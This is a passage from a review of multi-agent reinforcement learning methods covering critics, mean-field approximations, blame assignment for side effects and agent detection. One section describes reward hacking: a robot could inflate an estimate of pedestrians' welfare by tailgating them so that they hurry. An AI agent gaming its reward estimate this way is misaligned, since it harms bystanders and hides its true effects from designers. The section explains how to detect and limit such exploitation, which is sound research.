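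**Factored critics** split the team's value into one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add these up, Q_tot = Σᵢ Qᵢ, so ten agents with five actions each need only 50 values in a given situation. QMIX, which Keddouri and colleagues used, allows more complicated combinations, as long as Q_tot never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and together these choices are best for the team.

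QMIX's rule excludes some simple situations. Suppose two robots reach a doorway, and the team earns 1 point if exactly one of them goes through and 0 otherwise. Each robot should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes. But under the rule, a robot's ranking of its two actions cannot depend on what the other does at that moment, so no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ fits these rewards. Later methods relax the rule.

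**Attention** lets the critic learn which agents matter. In the method of Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agent i's critic computes

Qᵢ = fᵢ(gᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ)

where vⱼ summarises what agent j sees and does, gᵢ does the same for agent i, and fᵢ is a small network. The weights αⱼ add up to one and change from step to step. The agents' critics share most of their parameters, so the input grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square. The method also takes the co-players' actions from their current policies when it updates an actor. MADDPG takes them from the buffer, which can teach an agent to coordinate with partners who no longer behave that way.

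A cruder option is to ignore agents that are far away. In *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) gave each MADDPG critic data on only the agent itself and its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours and 90 agents, each critic would receive data on three agents instead of 90. The program still has to compare the distances between all pairs, but this takes little compute. The method's advantage in computing time widened beyond 45 agents. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, two neighbours were enough to match or beat full MADDPG's performance in groups of three to nine. The performance advantage was largest with five agents and then shrank, and they expect full MADDPG to perform better in larger groups, where two neighbours leave out too much information.

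**Mean-field methods** replace a crowd with an average. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts by splitting agent j's value into pairs:

Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

where k runs over its Nⱼ neighbours. The method then uses the neighbours' average action in place of their separate ones. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, under certain smoothness conditions, that the error of a related approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bound for 10,000 agents is a tenth of the bound for 100. But *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that splitting values into pairs can itself cause large errors. In Escape Room, for example, the formula above would make each additional puller worth the same, although nothing happens until the third one pulls.

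All these shortcuts discard information about others and keep whatever helps to predict the agent's own return or the team's. A critic that covers only near neighbours would leave out the village downstream of Cleanup's river. An attention critic would learn to give it no weight, since nothing the village does changes an agent's reward. An average over a crowd of a thousand people hardly shows that one of them uses a wheelchair.

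Training a single policy for many similar agents saves the most training time. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes a system that trained one policy for each of two types of building in a total of 26.7 minutes, then ran with up to 1,000 agents. According to the paper, methods with central training can usually handle only a few dozen. However, the system requires separable dynamics, meaning that each agent's actions change only its own state, so it excludes most of the direct harm this field is concerned with.

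#### What a model of other agents costs

Researchers often report how many steps of experience an agent needs, but seldom how long the computation takes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020) measured both for agents with and without a neural network that predicts a teammate's next action. In a small navigation game, one round of acting and learning took 0.110 seconds without the predictor and 0.328 seconds with it. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, it took 0.322 seconds without the predictor and 0.627 seconds with it. Agents with the predictor needed about three million fewer steps to reach a reward of 20 in the Stag Hunt, but took up to ten hours longer.

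The Stag Hunt result comes from two runs. Both games are quick to simulate, so saving steps matters less than it would on a physical robot, where each step takes longer. In the navigation game, even perfect predictions gave no clear benefit, because agents could do well by heading for the nearest free tile.

The number of network outputs also rises steeply if every agent trains a separate network to predict everyone's actions. With five actions each, ten agents need 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 outputs, and a hundred need 50,000. Walden and colleagues limited this growth by training one small network for each pair of agent types, such as predator watching prey, and reusing it for all pairs of agents of those types.

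### Assigning blame for harm

Harm that appears late is hard to trace to the actions that caused it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 points that occurs 500 steps from now lowers the value of a current action by only 0.7 points. In that time, five agents would take 2,500 actions, and the learner has to work out which ones contributed. *Be Considerate* scores the state that an agent leaves behind. This applies the penalty sooner, but only if the value function already predicts the harm.

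When several agents cause harm together, someone also has to decide how to divide the penalty. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible group. Their example is two cars approaching a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, they hold that group's behaviour fixed, let the others do their best to avoid a crash, and work out how likely a crash still is:

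| Cars that keep driving | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's responsibility is its average contribution, ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that nobody could have avoided. The method considers only outcomes within a fixed number of steps, so it assigns no blame for harm that appears later.

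The Shapley value is also expensive. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and a hundred form about 10³⁰. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a cheaper rule for side effects that no robot causes alone. In one of their simulations, a robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor is harmless, but several at once block the way for human workers. Their method has four steps:

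1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor computes the joint penalty R for the side effects of all the plans together.
3. For each robot i, the method finds the lowest penalty Rᵢᵐⁱⁿ that would have resulted if only that robot had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. It computes bᵢ = ½(R* + R − Rᵢᵐⁱⁿ), where R* is the largest possible penalty, and gives the robot the share Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ. (A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.)
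4. The robots plan again with these shares as individual penalties.

Suppose R* is 10 and two robots have caused a penalty of 6. One could have reduced it to 2, and the other could not have reduced it at all. Then b is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so their shares are 3.5 and 2.5. The second robot gets over 40% of the blame for something it could not prevent. Under Mu and Najib's rule, an agent that makes no difference to the outcome gets no blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares blame methods by properties like this one. One of its criteria comes from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

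In simulation, the method reduced side effects more than difference rewards or an adapted version of the *Be Considerate* reward, even though only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, computation took 12.4 minutes in the warehouse and 205 minutes in a version of Overcooked. However, the robots always put their own tasks first, so they won't avoid blocking the corridor if that makes their work even slightly less efficient, however much this inconveniences people. The monitor also has to be told in advance what counts as a side effect and how bad it is.

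### Finding out who is there

Nearly every method so far starts with a list of the other agents. Outside a simulator, a robot gets camera images or other sensor data, and has to work out which of the moving things in them are agents. In August 2026, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, proposed a way to do this from observation alone. A system looks for parts of the world that it can predict by assuming that something like itself is acting there:

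1. The system starts with the networks of an agent that has already learned a different task. They include a world model and a Q-function.
2. It observes a state s and assumes that an unknown agent is choosing an action. The Q-function gives each possible action aᵢ a probability P(aᵢ), which is higher for actions with better results.
3. It predicts the next state as a mixture, p*(s′ | s) = Σᵢ P(aᵢ) · q(s′ | s, aᵢ), where q is the world model's prediction for a given action.
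4. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and what happened next. Extra penalties keep the networks close to where they started and discourage spreading the probability over many actions.

The test started with networks from an agent that had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. The system watched another agent walk to the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random. It then had to play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched, averaged over five runs. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the system must have distinguished the agent from the decoy, since copying the decoy would not have earned this reward.

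The test is reasonable but indirect. The system never had to point out the agent, and exactly one was always present, so the experiment does not measure the rate of false alarms. The paper also reports no results without the food-collecting agent's networks, so it is unclear how much they helped. Kuhn and colleagues say they have not tested the system with several agents, partial views or changing policies, and they leave acting on what the other agent wants to future work.

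Detecting agents also differs from detecting who can be harmed. The cat and the human in the Empathic DQN experiments moved at random, just like the decoy, so a system that detects agents by their goals would probably ignore both. It would probably also miss a sleeping person, who does nothing that reveals a goal, but it would easily detect a delivery robot that has no welfare to protect.

### When the welfare estimate becomes the target

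Once an agent's reward includes an estimate of others' welfare, training favours whatever raises the estimate. Suppose a delivery robot estimates pedestrians' welfare from their walking speed, because people it has delayed tend to slow down. The robot could increase its reward by driving close behind people so that they hurry. The estimate may have been accurate on all the data the designer checked, because that data was collected before any robot had a reason to drive this way.

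Choosing the action with the highest estimated benefit to others is enough to produce a milder version of this problem. If ten actions all leave a bystander equally well off, random errors in the estimates will still make one of them look best. An agent that puts weight on that estimate will give up some of its own reward for a benefit that does not exist.

The closest case among the experiments described earlier is Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruistic agent, which increased the leader's choice by keeping the leader away from its apple. The measure of choice was computed correctly but was the wrong measure to use. The collapse that Keddouri and colleagues observed happened because their agents were learning from outdated rewards, not because they had found a way to inflate them. An experimenter with access to the true rewards can distinguish exploitation from outdated rewards by plotting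 the estimate alongside the true returns. If a policy is exploiting the estimate, the estimate rises while the true returns stay flat or fall.

Some of the rules from *Be Considerate* would limit the problem. If the agent uses the lowest of several value functions, a policy has to inflate all of their estimates at once. Under the "no negative change" rule, exaggerating a benefit adds no reward, although an agent could still gain by hiding a loss. Adding the estimate as a fixed potential would remove the incentive altogether, but it would also leave the best policy unchanged, so it could not make a selfish agent considerate.

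### From simulators to robots

Wong and colleagues list autonomous driving, traffic lights and energy use among the applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning, but they also found that many studies rest on unrealistic assumptions or do not carry over to other settings. Physical tests of whether robots limit their effects on others are small. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran their blame method on two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, in an indoor delivery task. They marked certain places on the map where the robots' presence counted as a side effect, and the layout made some side effects unavoidable:

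| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% |
| Difference reward | 39% |
| Adapted *Be Considerate* reward | 47% |
| Blame assignment, extended to unseen states | 10% |

The adapted *Be Considerate* reward did worse than using no remedy. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that the joint penalty was smaller with only two robots, so each robot was less careful. The robots planned their routes from a known model of the task and received the penalties from the monitor, so they did not have to learn who was affected or how badly.

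The simulated robot in the Empathic DQN study learned what harm was by colliding with a cat over many episodes. Nobody would allow a delivery robot to learn this way on a pavement, so a robot that had to learn about harm for itself would need another source of experience.
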